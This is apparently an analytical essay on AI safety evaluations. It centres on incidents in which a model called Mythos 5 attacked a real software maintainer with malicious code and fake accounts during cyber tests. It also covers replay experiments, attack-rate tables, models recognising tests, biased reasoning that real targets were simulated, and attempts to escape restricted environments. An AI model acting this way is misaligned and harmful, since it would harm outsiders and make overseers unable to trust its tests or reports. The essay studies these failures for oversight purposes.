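Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests that AISI ran in July, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model sent a malicious code change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the change. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

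Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had not told the models to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily also quotes AISI as saying it had not previously been clear that instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something) were necessary "when using models with alignment training", meaning training to act as people intend. In other words, the testers had relied on this training instead of an explicit rule.

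In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an investigation for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added to it as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the situation.

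After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking in all 25 replays even with all 16 additions. Only when the investigators also added a section headed "do not attack" did it usually stop, and it still attacked in three of 25. (In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did stop once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.)

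These results count against any test that only asks a model what it would do. Mythos 5 could give the right answer to a direct question and still do the opposite during a long, difficult task. Even a thousand of its good answers would have come from the wrong operating context for predicting its behaviour in such tasks.

Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. Anthropic found something similar in the PyPI incident. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from that run, without the rest of the task, those copies were much more likely than the original to take the results as signs of a real system.

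### Better and worse successors

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the incident. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also gives results from Anthropic's simulated exercise, which counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
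|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |

The last three models come from OpenAI and are in order of release. GPT-5.5 had no failures in 500 runs, which by the rule of three puts its failure probability below 0.6 per cent. Each scenario was run five times, so the runs were not fully independent, but counting each scenario only once still gives a bound of 3 per cent. The next model's failure rate was 7 per cent, and the one after that reached 32 per cent. GPT-5.5's results may have accurately reflected its own reliability in these scenarios, but they predicted its successors' behaviour poorly.

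The models' written reasoning might have given some warning. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason it wrote down was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable successor would probably overcome more of those obstacles. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, a reason that greater ability would not remove. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so this is only a clue, but it is the kind Leibniz recommended looking for.

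The same model could also act differently from a different starting point. When the investigators put GPT-5.5 into the middle of Mythos 5's original task, with the earlier steps of the attack already taken, it often continued. They counted preparation for an attack in that experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Why the improvement is hard to interpret

The later Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

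A simple model shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test of its conduct, and otherwise attacks in a share $h$ of runs. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, the observed attack rate is

$$(1-a)\,h.$$

For Mythos 5, with $a$ at 2 per cent and an attack rate of 60 per cent, $h$ is about 61 per cent. If Opus 5 had the same underlying tendency, suspecting a test in half its runs would lower its attack rate only to about 31 per cent. On these assumptions, awareness could explain the whole improvement, to an attack rate of 1 per cent, only if Opus 5 suspected a test in about 98 per cent of runs.

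Nobody knows how often a model recognises a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 raised the idea of a test unprompted in 2 per cent of runs, but when investigators asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned a test of its conduct. The question may have prompted the idea, but earlier models showed a similar gap between recognising a test and mentioning it. When testers gave Anthropic's models coding work in a simulated AI laboratory, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than the older Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell tests from real use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when people are testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

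A model that treats a website as a simulation may attack it because nobody would get hurt, which makes the test results look worse than its conduct in real use would be. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may be too high. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the higher rate without treating the simulation as an excuse, and the attacks did break the rules of the exercise. The Claude results may be too low, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would, so ranking the two companies' models from this table would be unwise.

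Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model has written that its environment is simulated. A model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it wrote that a real maintainer was simulated. The researchers also cite OpenAI's finding that its models described their environment as simulated in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. At that rate, models would make this mistake in about 7,600 of every million tasks. Most of these mistakes would presumably be harmless, but in Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

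There is some evidence that the newer models really did improve. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on how far they bent evidence to justify what they were doing, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Anthropic was not tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newer models, so it was not training them to pass this test.

In a better-controlled comparison, Anthropic went back to a point halfway through Mythos 5's training and continued from there with more practice in respecting limits. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Both models had the same starting point, so better training is a plausible cause of the difference. But the model might also have learned to recognise the tests, because some of the practice, like the tests, used impossible tasks where the right response was to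 stop.

Some of the improvement may also be a return to normal after an unusually bad model. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models' rates of 31 and 33 per cent were far below Mythos 5's, but above the 21 and 22 per cent of the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The trend was clearer on another test, which measured how often models tried to break out of a restricted environment. Opus 4.6 tried in 56 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

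Anthropic now simulates the incidents as a standard part of its testing before release, which should catch models that repeat Mythos 5's mistakes. But as developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on these simulations, good results will become weaker evidence of how models will behave in other situations, much as Goodhart found with measures of the money supply.

### Evidence from real use

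Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial test settings. After the incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about. This suggests that such misconduct is rare, but the transcripts came from the company's own testing, training and other internal work, so they are weak evidence of how Claude behaves with customers. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If it tends to overlook some kind of misconduct, it would miss the problem both while working and while reviewing.

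The number of incidents that companies announce is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. If the number of reports rises after such a change, the models may be worse or the company may be finding more of the problems that occur.

A fairer test would be for developers to publish forecasts before each release of how often they expect particular kinds of misconduct in real use, based on their tests. Outsiders could later compare these forecasts with a sample of real work. Forecasts that stayed accurate over several generations of increasingly capable models would be good evidence that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. If misconduct was repeatedly more common than forecast, and the gap grew as models became more capable,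 the evidence would favour the doubters. Even accurate forecasts would not rule out Bostrom's system, because it would behave as expected until it had an opportunity that no earlier model had.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity as it runs. If they could identify the activity that occurs when the network suspects a test, they could suppress it and run the test again. The improvement would seem to depend on recognising tests if attacks returned, but not if they stayed rare. This result would be only as reliable as the researchers' identification of that activity, since a network might recognise tests in more than one way.

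So far this kind of evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 gave weak evidence that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. In a separate experiment, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Both findings are reasons not to take its written reasoning at face value, but they are much weaker evidence than the programmer got by reading the code with two-digit years.

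### Outside evaluators with inside access

Only the companies have much of the relevant evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's training had favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence, but they did not know enough about that training to check. Anthropic had that information, and it disclosed the decision to drop the practice with impossible tasks.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Evaluators with this kind of access could compare a released model with versions that the company rejected and find out what changed in training when behaviour improved. They could also write tests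 that the developers have not seen.

Independent evaluators are useful even when a company is candid. In July, Anthropic took its models' written reasoning as evidence that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An outside investigator might have objected sooner, because they would have had less at stake in the more comforting explanation.

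Models keep changing, even when evaluators have inside access. Investigating one model's training can take months, and the conclusions apply to a successor only if the evaluators also know which parts of the training stayed the same. Anthropic's September assessment compared Mythos 5 with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. By the time AISI published its replay in October, there was already another successor to test, Opus 5.5.
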